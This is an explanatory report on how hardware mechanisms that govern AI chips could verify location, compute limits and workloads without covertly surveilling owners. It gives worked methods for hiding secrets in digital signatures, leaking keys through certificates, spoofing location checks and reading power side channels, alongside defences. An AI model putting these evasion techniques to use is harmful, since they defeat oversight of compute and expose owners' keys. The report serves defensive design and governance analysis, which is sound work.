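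Dalrymple requires a flexHEG to work over a one-way link, even for optional functions such as location checks. One of his reasons, separate from the owner's privacy, was that people running a very dangerous AI system may want it to have no channel to the outside world, and a security mechanism that needed one would create a loophole.

A diode on the link that brings in rules protects only that link. The owner's results still have to leave the machine, and in a flexHEG they pass through the guarantee processor, which may also encrypt them. Bad firmware could hide extra data in those results. So the owner needs to control outgoing traffic too, for example with a gateway that sends it only to addresses the owner has chosen.

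If the mechanism sends nothing out, the authority also loses a way to learn remotely which devices need inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device could send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors could investigate any device that stopped sending it. Without such signals, the authority has to rely on visits or on an enclosure that disables the chip when somebody opens it.

### Letting the owner carry the message

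When information does have to leave the device, the owner should be the one who sends it. The device can write a certificate to a file, and the owner can read it and decide whether to pass it on. The device then needs no network connection of its own, and the authority doesn't find out when the device was running or what network address it used. The owner can also keep copies and compare them to see whether the certificates have started to contain more than they used to.

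The owner also has to be able to read the message, which Clipper's users could not do. A digital signature allows this because it protects a message from alteration without hiding its contents. An owner worried about eavesdroppers can encrypt the certificate after reading it. The flexHEG proposals don't settle whether the owner must be able to read what the device sends. Petrie and colleagues list a regulator among the possible recipients of encrypted data from the device, and an owner couldn't read a message encrypted for a regulator. A design meant to rule out covert surveillance should forbid such messages.

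A readable certificate for a compute limit might contain the period covered, the version of the rule, the word "yes" and a signature. The owner can check all of this except the random-looking part of the signature. That part could hide data, so it needs its own defences, as nonces do.

### Using location as a test case

A government has several ways to find out whether a chip has gone to China, and some reveal much more about the chip's owner than others.

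One way is to time the chip's replies. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip is d kilometres away, the signal has to cover at least 2d, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that

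2d ≤ 200t, and therefore d ≤ 100t.

A reply after 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark, and a reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the same rule for one-way times.

The round-trip time gives a maximum distance, because congestion and detours make the chip look farther away than it is. IAPS gives the example of a packet that travels 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. An owner who deliberately adds delay only makes the result less reassuring, so a smuggler has to make replies arrive early. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so allowing for them would raise the bound to 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. From a moderate amount of experimentation, IAPS estimated that using this safer figure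 might fail to confirm the location of nearby chips more than half the time.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists two other ways to cheat. Smugglers could rent "dark fibre", a private line that avoids the usual detours and congestion. Signals on it still can't exceed the speed of light in fibre, but the chip can seem closer than it is if a landmark's estimates are calibrated to ordinary internet traffic. Smugglers could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. The method is still cheap, as Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They report that a rudimentary version already works on H100 chips.

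A rough location is often enough. Kuala Lumpur is about 2,000 km from the Chinese mainland, so a reply within 10 milliseconds to a landmark there would show that the Malaysian cloud company's chips were not in mainland China, even if the signal had gone by radio. Checking location is harder near a border. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a 1-millisecond reply to a landmark in Gdansk wouldn't show which of the two a chip was in.

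Each check reveals to the landmark the chip's rough location, which chip replied, the network address it replied from, and that it was running at the time. Frequent checks would show when the owner added, moved or retired hardware. IAPS says its methods would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", but it also suggests that regulators could use them to find large clusters of chips and estimate roughly how big a model someone is training. That goes well beyond checking whether a chip is in China.

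Petrie and colleagues describe two ways to reveal less. The device could delay its replies until they only just confirm that it is in the permitted region. Or it could start the exchange without identifying itself, time the landmark's answer, and give the owner a certificate stating only that the device is in an allowable area. The landmark would still see a network address, and hiding it behind a relay would add delay. The authority could also refuse to answer anonymous requests. Timed replies need a live two-way connection, so O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air-gapped data centres as an open question.

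Timed replies also depend on the chip's private key staying secret. Someone who extracts it can leave a decoy near the landmark and move the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program races different parts of the chip against each other and records the order in which they finish. Across 24 Nvidia H200 chips, it identified the right one 98.8 per cent of the time, and using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made the program run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. The method would also worry a cautious owner, because the chip must run the authority's program and return many measurements that are hard to check for hidden content.

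A satellite positioning receiver can calculate its own position without sending anything, by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Ordinary GPS is too easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who did it for about $200. Its signals also often fail to penetrate data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Dalrymple's version uses satellites that constantly broadcast cryptographically authenticated signals. An antenna picks these up, and a data diode carries them in to the chip. Europe's Galileo satellites already offer an authenticated service, and O'Gara and colleagues mention another, Satellite Time and Location.

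With this arrangement, nothing leaves the building unless the owner sends a certificate. However, the device has a much more exact position than a timed reply would give, accurate to a few metres in good conditions. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warns that satellite positioning on a chip may track every movement and can be intrusive. The diode keeps that record of movements inside the building, but if the owner later removed the diode, new firmware might be able to send the record out.

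The receive-only method is also easier to cheat. Authentication proves that a satellite sent the signal, but not where the antenna was. Smugglers could leave an antenna in Malaysia and forward the raw signals to a chip in China. All the signals would arrive late by the same amount, so the chip would calculate the antenna's position and treat the delay as an error in its own clock. Timed replies resist this trick because nobody can sign a random number before receiving it, but a chip that only receives signals can't set such a test.

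O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a secure clock near the chip to catch replayed signals. Forwarding a signal over 2,000 km of fibre delays it by at least 10 milliseconds, which an accurate clock would reveal. But a clock that is off by one part in a million drifts by that much in less than three hours. If the chip corrected its clock from the same broadcasts, the smugglers could add the delay gradually. The chip would therefore need a far steadier clock inside its enclosure, perhaps an atomic one.

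Timed replies are harder for an owner to fake than satellite reception, but easier for an authority to abuse. For a machine that is already online, an anonymous timed reply seems a reasonable compromise when the check only has to distinguish places as far apart as Malaysia and China. An air-gapped machine would need the satellite method and the better clock.

It may also be possible to check a chip's location without using its electronics. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick chips at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The chip would transmit nothing, but its owner would have to wipe it first and might not want to reinstall hardware that a foreign government had handled. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the more ambitious suggestion that a strong enough flexHEG would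 make location checks unnecessary, because governments could control what the chips did wherever they were.

### Rules a chip can't check alone

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, came to think that Dalrymple's original plan to have the chip check every rule itself was probably infeasible, at least for early versions.

Some rules depend on things a chip can't observe. A program that searches software for security flaws may do the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them. Other rules are too vague. Nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to test for it, especially when the developer may be trying to cheat. Developers could also evade a limit on model size by splitting a system into parts and training each one separately. To detect this, a regulator might need basic facts about all their training runs. Petrie and colleagues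 also doubt that anyone could justifiably trust a new device enough to do without physical inspections. Inspectors need a list of who has the chips and where.

These are good reasons to think that owners will have to share some information, but they don't show that the chip has to send it. A developer can give a regulator documents or answer questions. Petrie and colleagues themselves suggest letting a regulator's representative read detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. An AI agent might eventually do the reading and pass on only its conclusion. The owner would know about all these disclosures, and the device could be limited to the few questions it can answer in one line.

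Privacy also depends on whether the device verifies or enforces. A verifying device lets its owner prove a claim to somebody else, while an enforcing device blocks any work that breaks its rules. Enforcement can be more private, since a device that blocks forbidden training runs doesn't have to report the permitted ones. But Petrie and colleagues warn that enforcement gives whoever sets the rules a great deal of power at very little cost, and keeping the rules current may mean forcing owners to install updates.

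Each verification reveals something, but the owner decides when to verify, unless a government compels them. A device that only verifies can also keep running without further updates, so an owner who trusts the current firmware can keep it. The authority then has to rely on penalties for owners who break the rules or refuse to prove they haven't. Petrie and colleagues think this arrangement, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea.

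They also describe a middle course called a binding commitment, in which the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period, can't cancel it early, and can prove to others that it is in force. For example, two rival states could each agree to cap their training runs for a year if the other did the same. If the devices could check the cap themselves, each side would only have to send proof of the commitment.

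## Could permitted messages or emissions carry hidden information?

An owner who reads every certificate before sending it could still miss a secret hidden in the digital signature. Even a certificate that says only "yes" needs a signature, typically 64 random-looking bytes, and most signature schemes give the device some choice over those bytes. Firmware could use that choice to leak a secret while keeping the certificate true, correctly signed and in the published format.

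### Counting missiles without revealing where they are

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count American Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that the messages from the silos needed signatures that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), each silo would therefore have contained a sealed unit with a missile sensor and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The United States was in the same position as the owner of an AI chip with a treaty device inside it.

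Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that the signatures could carry more than the agreed answer. His first version could hide only a couple of bits, but ten bits are enough to give each of 1,000 silos its own number. ScienceBlogs reports that the NSA accepted that the attack was possible in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States dropped the plan because of its cost. Some of the story is uncertain, since Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later, and one reader of the blog doubted that he had named the right missile.

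Simmons called his discovery a subliminal channel. *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) illustrates it with two prisoners who may exchange messages only if a warden can read them. In the simplest version, set out a year later, the sender has two secret encryption keys. A message encrypted with either one decrypts to the same text under the warden's key, so the warden sees nothing unusual. A receiver who knows both secret keys can tell which one the sender used, and so learns one extra bit.

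Signatures have room for much more. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, used a scheme by Taher ElGamal in which a large prime p and a number ω are public. The signer keeps a secret key u and publishes k = ω^u mod p. Signing a message m takes three steps:

1. Pick a random number r.
2. Compute x = ω^r mod p.
3. Find the y that satisfies m = ux + ry (mod p − 1). The signature is the pair x, y.

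Anyone can check the signature by testing whether k^x · x^y = ω^m (mod p). But somebody who knows u can also rearrange the equation in step 3 to get

r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1).

The signer can use a hidden message as r, and a receiver who knows u can read it. As a small example, let p = 23, ω = 5 and u = 6. To sign the message 11 and hide the number 7, the signer computes x = 5^7 mod 23 = 17 and y = 9. The receiver computes (11 − 6 × 17) / 9 (mod 22) and gets 7, while everyone else sees a valid signature on 11.

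At realistic sizes, the hidden message can be as long as the visible one. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature, so one or two certificates could carry a 256-bit encryption key. The receiver needs the device's signing key to read the hidden message, but a maker that installs the key at the factory could easily keep a copy.

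### Leaking a key eight bits at a time

A dishonest maker can read information hidden in a device's output without having a copy of its signing key. In *Kleptography*, Young and Yung (1997) studied how the designer of a cryptographic device could use cryptography against its buyers. The device hides its user's secrets in its normal output and protects them with the maker's public key. Someone who takes the device apart will find the public key but can't use it to read what other devices have leaked.

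After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, asked what an agency could do by secretly replacing an encryption algorithm with its own version, which they called an algorithm-substitution attack. Their most general attack works on any encryption scheme that keeps no record between messages and uses at least about seven random bits. The altered code picks its random bits so that a secret function of each encrypted message equals the next bit of the user's key, so a 128-bit key leaks after 128 messages. The messages decrypt normally, and even a user who knows their own key can't distinguish them from the original algorithm's. Bellare and colleagues had no evidence that any agency had done this.

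Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, extended the attack to signatures. They found that a single random bit is enough for the attack if the attacker can recover it from the signature, as in many real schemes. They warned that the signatures then used in web certificates and common secure-connection protocols were vulnerable.

On an AI chip that issues a compute certificate every ten minutes, the attack could work as follows. The altered firmware contains a secret function F that turns any signature into an 8-bit number. It divides the owner's 256-bit storage key into 32 pieces of 8 bits each. Suppose the first piece is 10110010. The device signs the certificate using some random r, applies F to the signature, and keeps trying new values of r until the result is 10110010. Each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance, so the device needs about 256 attempts on average.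 If one attempt takes a tenth of a millisecond, the search takes about 26 milliseconds. Then

256 bits ÷ 8 bits per certificate = 32 certificates, and

32 × 10 minutes = 320 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes.

The authority applies F to each certificate it receives and joins the results. Without knowing the secret inside F, the owner could study thousands of these certificates and find no pattern. Hiding 16 bits in each certificate would halve the total time needed for the leak, but would take about 65,536 attempts, or 6.6 seconds of computing, per certificate.

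At this rate, the device leaks 144 bytes a day, so leaking a one-terabyte AI model would take about 19 million years. Encryption keys are a greater concern because they are much smaller, and an attacker who has already copied the encrypted model or recorded the owner's network traffic needs only the key to read it.

Nonces present the same problem because they are also supposed to look random. Bellare and colleagues point out that a device could choose a nonce that reveals the key for the rest of a conversation, or the internal state of a rigged random number generator, which would let an attacker predict later keys.

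Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in the 2000s and later withdrew, may have been rigged. Whoever chose its published constants could have kept a secret number and used it to predict all later output from a short sample. Ateniese and colleagues refer to the generator's "potential sabotage", though nobody has publicly proved that anyone kept the number. A device using this generator could have exposed its owner while following the standard exactly.

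### Taking away the device's choices

Bellare and colleagues concluded that the weakness was the "danger of choice". A device can hide information in a message only if several versions of it would be acceptable, so a defence has to remove the choice or prevent the device from controlling it.

Some signature schemes allow only one valid signature for each message and key. A long-established example uses the RSA algorithm. The signer hashes the message and computes

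σ = H(m)^d mod n,

where d is the secret key. The verifier checks that σ^e = H(m) mod n, and for a properly made key only one σ passes. Altered firmware has to produce that σ or get caught. Ateniese and colleagues proved that such schemes resist any substituted algorithm whose signatures always verify. Bellare and colleagues proved a similar result for encryption, in which the attacker's advantage is exactly zero.

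A deterministic signature scheme doesn't by itself stop firmware from hiding information in its signatures. In many such schemes, the signer is supposed to calculate r from the message and the secret key, so an honest device always produces the same signature for a given message. But the verifier doesn't know the secret key and will accept a signature made with any other r, so dishonest firmware can still choose r itself.

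The proofs also assume that the altered device always produces valid output. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, argued that this seemingly harmless assumption severely limits the attacker. Firmware could sign correctly until it receives one particular secret message to sign, and then output its key instead of a signature. Testing would almost certainly never find the trigger, but an authority that supplies the random challenge for each certificate could send it at any time. The owner can block this particular attack by having a separate computer verify every signature before it leaves the building, because the key would fail the check.

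The firmware must also have no choice over the rest of the certificate, since it could hide data in a serial number or the last digits of a timestamp. RSA signatures are also only a temporary solution, because a large enough quantum computer would break them.

If the scheme does need a random number, the owner can help choose it. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed this for treaty verification, with the host country as the warden. The signer first commits to a random number without revealing it. The warden replies with a random number of its own, and the signer has to combine the two. Desmedt used a different signature scheme, but the idea is easy to show with ElGamal's:

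1. The device picks a secret number a and sends the owner's computer A = ω^a mod p.
2. The owner's computer picks a random number b and sends it to the device.
3. The device signs using r = a + b.
4. The owner's computer checks that the x in the signature equals A · ω^b mod p.

In the toy example, if a = 3 and b = 4, then r is 7. The owner's computer has received A = 5^3 mod 23 = 10 and calculates 5^4 mod 23 = 4. It multiplies them to get 40, which is 17 mod 23, and this matches x. The device had to fix a before seeing b, so it couldn't steer the result. The owner's computer never learns r, which matters to the authority because anyone who knows r can calculate the signing key and forge certificates.

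This protocol requires a short exchange of messages for every signature. The device could also fake a failure whenever it got a result it was programmed to reject, then start again with a new a. The owner would see the failures but might blame them on a bug, so repeated failures should count as evidence of tampering.

A third defence changes the signature after the device has made it. In 2015, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz introduced the cryptographic reverse firewall, which protects an owner from a machine that someone may have corrupted. In the version by Ateniese and colleagues, the firewall checks that each signature is valid, then replaces it with a randomly chosen valid signature on the same message, which removes anything hidden in the original. The firewall needs no secret keys, so it can run on a cheap computer that the owner controls, but it works only with signature schemes that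 let an outsider re-randomise a signature.

The firewall also has to shut down permanently after the first invalid signature it receives. Otherwise the device could send a valid signature for a 0 and an invalid one for a 1, and the authority could read the bits from which certificates arrived. At one certificate every ten minutes, leaking a 256-bit key would take 42 hours and 40 minutes. Ateniese and colleagues proved that any reverse firewall for signatures must meet this requirement if it is to let good signatures through and still prevent forgery. One faulty signature could therefore cut off the certificates that keep the owner's chips licensed, so somebody needs a procedure for investigating and restarting.

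More complicated protocols are harder to protect. *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum world* (Niot, 2025) builds on existing reverse firewalls for protocols in which two machines agree on a key, and notes that recent work has found such firewalls challenging to design for practical secure connections. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no symmetric encryption scheme can by itself withstand a substituted algorithm combined with a separate theft of keys. In the flexHEG proposals, the guarantee processor encrypts some of the owner's traffic, which gives it many more chances to hide data than a certificate does. For certificates, the simplest choice is a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, which the owner's computer checks.

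None of this cryptography deals with timing. Altered firmware could send a message slightly early for a 0 and slightly late for a 1, and Bellare and colleagues left such attacks out of their model. An owner can easily remove most of this timing channel by collecting certificates and forwarding them once a day. A live connection needs equipment that holds messages and releases them on a fixed schedule.

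### A gateway that sends only hashes

A few certificates won't be enough if an authority wants evidence about all the data going in and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a gateway on every link between an AI cluster and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the authority only the hashes. The authority can later pick some of the hashes and require the owner to produce the matching data in a separate facility, which would check the data without showing it to the authority directly.

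The authority wouldn't need to check much. Suppose an owner has misreported one record in every thousand. Each random check then has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the problem, so 3,200 checks find it with probability

1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96 per cent.

Under the paper's deliberately pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year. Nearly all the hashed data would stay in the owner's storage.

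Much of the design is meant to stop owners from hiding things from the authority, but it also protects the owner from the authority's equipment. The hashes travel on a dedicated optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light and has no processor or firmware, gives the owner a copy of everything on that fibre. The owner also has the original traffic, and the gateway's specification would be public, so the owner can recalculate every hash. Any given data has only one correct hash, so the hash processor, like a device with unique signatures, has no alternative valid outputs that could carry hidden information.

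The hashes also pass through a stage that the owner controls, which resets their timing. This stops the hash processor from signalling through small delays or changes in the light. The authority has its own splitter after this stage, so it can check that the owner hasn't altered the hashes.

Each side therefore trusts its own equipment and the physics of the splitters, and neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied or find one that both trust. This is a big advantage, because it is very hard to prove that nobody altered a chip during design or manufacture.

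The gateway also uses coin flips to overwrite network packet fields, such as port numbers, that can hold almost any value and could therefore carry hidden data. Fixed values would make connections easier to hijack, so the gateway needs random values that neither side can choose. Each side's device commits to a string of random bits, then both reveal their strings, and the gateway combines them with XOR, which gives 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if either string is random. The devices prepare these values in bulk, and the gateway uses them in a fixed order so that both sides can check that it used the right ones.

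The owner's copy of the hashes may reveal a leak only after it has happened. A false 256-bit hash could carry a whole encryption key. The owner would find the mismatch, so the surveillance would no longer be covert, but the key would already have leaked. The stage that resets the timing could prevent this by holding each hash until the owner's computer has checked it.

Correct hashes can also reveal information, because the authority can guess the data and check whether its hash matches. Chatbots produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and often send them one at a time. A model might have 200,000 possible tokens. If each token went out in a predictable packet with its own hash, the authority could calculate all 200,000 hashes in advance and use them to look up the text.

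Longer messages are harder to guess from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues assume an attacker with a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner, which could try 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, there are 1,000^n likely sequences of n tokens, so in a month the attacker could try every likely sequence of six tokens, or about half of those with seven. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or calculating one hash for every 100 packets. This protects text that the authority doesn't know, but if the authority already has a document and can reconstruct the packets exactly, it can still confirm that the document passed through the gateway.

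Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation, but they say the design still needs empirical validation. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and other products already do most of its individual jobs. The owner would depend on the separate facility that checks the data, which they leave to other researchers. They also assume physical monitoring of the data centre to ensure data leaves only through the gateway, so the authority may have its own sensors or inspectors close to the chips.

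### Power draw and electromagnetic emissions

A chip's power draw changes with its work, and so does the magnetic field around its power cables. Someone with a sensor in the right place can learn about the work without receiving any message from the chip.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 open AI models and 25 other workloads, including sitting idle. A classifier then labelled each sample as training a model, using one (inference), or something other than AI. It was right 97 per cent of the time, even on models it had not seen before. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

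The equipment doesn't need to be especially fast. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million measurements a second, but their classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate with 38,000 a second, a rate that ordinary audio equipment can handle. Almost all the useful information was at frequencies below 20 kilohertz. Training stood out mainly because the power signal briefly becomes quieter when the chip updates the model's parameters.

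Even slower measurements can be revealing. Gargiulo and Kulp describe a 2026 study in which Rahman and Tajdari used the chip's own monitoring software, which reports power, temperature and other figures. One reading a second was enough to reliably detect language model training when the operator wasn't trying to hide it. An owner should therefore be careful about agreeing to send a chip maker even just power or temperature readings. If the declared function D covers only total compute, a stream of power readings reveals more than D allows.

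*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, in which a challenger sends the chip puzzles and times its replies. Some puzzles keep many parts of the chip busy at once, some have to run one step after another, and others test whether data is in the chip's own memory. Other work on the chip changes the response times, so the challenger can estimate how heavily the chip is being used without trusting its firmware. The owner would normally know about these tests because the chip has to run them. On a shared chip, however, another customer might be able to estimate usage in the same way by timing ordinary-looking jobs.

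Physical leaks can reveal much more than whether a chip is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that used them to recover the structure of neural networks and their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Others reconstructed users' text from traces of which parts of a model were active. Two of the studies they list, both from 2026, concern electromagnetic attacks at longer range. Even with a data diode in place, altered firmware could also transmit data deliberately by varying how hard the chip works in a pattern that a nearby sensor could detect.

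The H200 experiment used a single chip and needed a probe on that chip's own cables, so its reach as a spying method is limited. A meter outside the building would measure thousands of chips together, and the experiment doesn't show what anyone could learn from that. An owner's first defence is therefore to control physical access to the hardware and inspect its power supplies.

Shielding should help most with high-frequency radio emissions, while slowly changing magnetic fields are harder to block. In copper, a field changing at 20 kilohertz falls to a little over a third of its strength after about half a millimetre, but at 200 hertz this takes nearly 5 millimetres. That is a problem because the phases of AI work that Gargiulo and Kulp measured were easiest to tell apart below 200 hertz. The varying current also flows through the shielded box's power cable. Filters can smooth the current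 before it leaves the box, but removing slow variations takes capacitors or batteries that store enough energy to fill the dips.

Random noise is a weaker defence because training repeats the same steps many times. An observer who aligns and averages N recordings reduces the noise by a factor of √N. Noise ten times as strong as the signal would shrink to the signal's strength after 100 repetitions, or less than two minutes at one second per training step. Running extra work to keep the power draw constant would hide more, but the owner would pay for the electricity and lose computing time.

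Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training as inference, in another 680 recordings. Their results suggest that changing the workload is an inefficient way to get privacy. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent on the models for which they report the slowdown. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the remaining one 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An additional rule raised detection of that one to at least 98 per cent. They didn't test shielding or added noise.

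Physical protection therefore looks more promising for an honest owner than disguising the work, at least against sensors that someone has to bring into the building, such as a clamp on a power cable, which the owner can find. It won't help against a sensor that came with the hardware, because the owner can't easily find a measuring circuit inside a sealed enclosure that disables the chip when anyone opens it.

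## How can an owner check that the device matches its published design?

An owner could in principle find a power sensor hidden inside a sealed enclosure by comparing the device with its published design, which wouldn't include the sensor. Somebody has to read the source code and circuit plans and judge them harmless. Somebody also has to check that the firmware file was built from that source code, that the device is running that file, and that the silicon matches the plans. A failure at any step undermines the rest, and checking the silicon is by far the hardest.

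### Designs that anyone can read

Makers of security chips usually keep their designs secret, partly because of how chips are certified, according to the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang's blog post *Baochip-1x*. Certification schemes such as Common Criteria treat a flaw as less serious if it is hard to find, and publishing a design makes its flaws easier to find. An open chip can therefore score worse than a closed one, which matters because large customers such as banks and governments insist on certification.

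Some security hardware has an open design. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners launched in 2019, publishes the circuits and firmware of a complete root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started in 2022, is a smaller open block that goes inside a larger data-centre chip. It measures the first firmware to load and signs attestations.

The published circuits of Huang's own chip, the Baochip-1x, let outsiders look for flaws more easily than they could in a closed chip. After looking through them, a reader of his post commented that the encryption block seemed to use a protective technique that researchers had shown to be leaky in 2005, and that OpenTitan's version was better. Huang, who hadn't designed the block, said the criticism could well be right. CrossBar, the company behind the block, later published a response explaining its design choices.

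AI may make this kind of review cheaper. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), Hasan, Hasan and colleagues had AI agents examine one module of an open Nvidia AI accelerator, the one that receives configuration commands. The agents found that the module never checks whether a sender has permission, then wrote tests to run in a simulator. In 30 of the 31 tests, the module passed an unauthorised request on to another part of the accelerator. The remaining request was for an unused address. The missing check may not be a vulnerability, because other circuits on a finished chip might block such requests before they reach the module.

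An open block inside a closed chip has a similar limitation. An owner can read every circuit in Caliptra, but the proprietary circuits around it might be able to bypass it. Huang says everything that computes on data in the Baochip-1x is open to inspection, while the internal data bus, the USB connection and the analogue parts are closed. He calls the closed parts effectively wires, because whatever goes in one end should come out the other, but he concedes that he can't definitively rule out a back door in them. He saved money by fitting his processors into unused space on a chip CrossBar was already making, so the silicon also includes CrossBar's proprietary ARM processor. The owner has to trust that this processor is switched off.

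### From source code to firmware

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a device runs. Two people who compile the same source often get different files, because compilers may record details such as the date and folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so everyone gets the same file. The owner can then compile the published source and compare the result's hash with that of the maker's firmware, or ask someone else to do it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that one person who gets a different result and publishes it is enough to expose a substituted file.

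Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why clean source code doesn't guarantee a clean program. His attack works like this:

1. The attacker alters a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this. So the attacker makes another alteration, which recognises when the compiler is compiling its own source and inserts both alterations into the new compiler.
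3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both alterations from the source.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But every new compiler built with the installed one still contains the alterations, and every login program it compiles accepts the secret password. Thompson added that an attacker could use the same method at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor, where it would be even harder to detect.

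Reproducible builds can't expose an altered compiler on their own, because everyone who uses it gets the same altered file. David A. Wheeler developed a method for detecting such alterations called diverse double-compiling. Suppose an owner distrusts compiler A, which its makers built from its own source, but also has an unrelated compiler B. The owner uses B to compile A's source. The resulting program should behave like A, although its machine code will differ because B translates source code differently. The owner then uses this program to compile A's source again, and the output should match the original A bit for bit. If it does, A contains nothing that its source doesn't, unless B has a matching alteration.

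Chip designers also use something like a compiler, software that turns a circuit description into the shapes that a factory prints. An altered version could add circuits that aren't in the description. Most of this software is proprietary, as are many of the factory files it needs, so outsiders can't easily repeat the process and compare results. Huang estimates that a mature open-source alternative for competitive chips could take more than a decade.

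### From firmware to a running device

Once the owner trusts a firmware file, measured boot can show that the device loaded it. A chip such as a TPM records hashes of the software loaded at start-up, called measurements, and signs the record. Trask and colleagues used this method to test Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with other organisations' private questions. They ran the model on a machine with an Nvidia H100, inside an enclave, a protected area with encrypted memory that kept the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from the evaluators. Before sending anything in, each side could check the hardware's signature, confirm that the signed record included a fresh random number it had supplied, and compare the measurements with those of software it had rebuilt from source.

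Attestation rests on several assumptions:

- The secret burned into the chip at manufacture has stayed secret.
- The maker has issued certificates only for genuine chips.
- The lowest layers of code are honest. These are closed-source, so Trask and colleagues had to trust the processor's maker for them.
- Nobody has changed the software since the device measured it. If the software allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could alter it after the device has signed the report.

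These assumptions suit a cloud customer better than the owner of an AI chip. An enclave is meant to protect a customer from the cloud company, and Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and chip maker would have to collude to defeat it. But the owner of an AI chip may distrust the maker, which can issue false certificates alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest a partial remedy, in which every party that monitors manufacturing publishes its own list of device keys and outsiders compare the lists. This would expose a key that the maker invented later, but it wouldn't reveal whether somebody had copied a genuine key.

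Physical attacks make copied keys a realistic worry. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks on confidential computing, which includes enclaves. The attacker generally needed access to the machine to tap or interfere with its electronics, and some of the attacks exposed the keys used for attestation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that researchers also found many vulnerabilities in SGX, an Intel system from 2015. Petrie and Aarne describe another common physical attack, in which a well-timed, sudden change in voltage makes a chip accept firmware with an invalid signature. Designers can defend against this by making the chip repeat the signature check several times.

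Attacks that extract a chip's attestation key can be used against an honest owner, although people usually discuss them as attacks by whoever holds the machine. Someone who has extracted the key from one genuine chip could put it in a doctored device and swap that device for the owner's during delivery. The doctored device would then falsely attest that it runs the firmware the owner expects.

### Trojans in the silicon

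A correct attestation shows which file a chip loaded but does not verify the circuits that run it. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to those circuits, and no firmware update can remove it. Most companies that design chips send their designs to another company's factory, so an attacker has several chances to interfere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a state could insert a back door into an entire production run during design, manufacture or packaging. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, says that researchers have explored this problem less than attacks on finished chips.

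Some Trojans don't add any circuits. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes Trojans made by changing only the doping, the small amounts of other elements that factories add to silicon to control how it conducts. Transistors need the right type of dopant in each place, either one that gives the silicon spare electrons or one that leaves it short of them.

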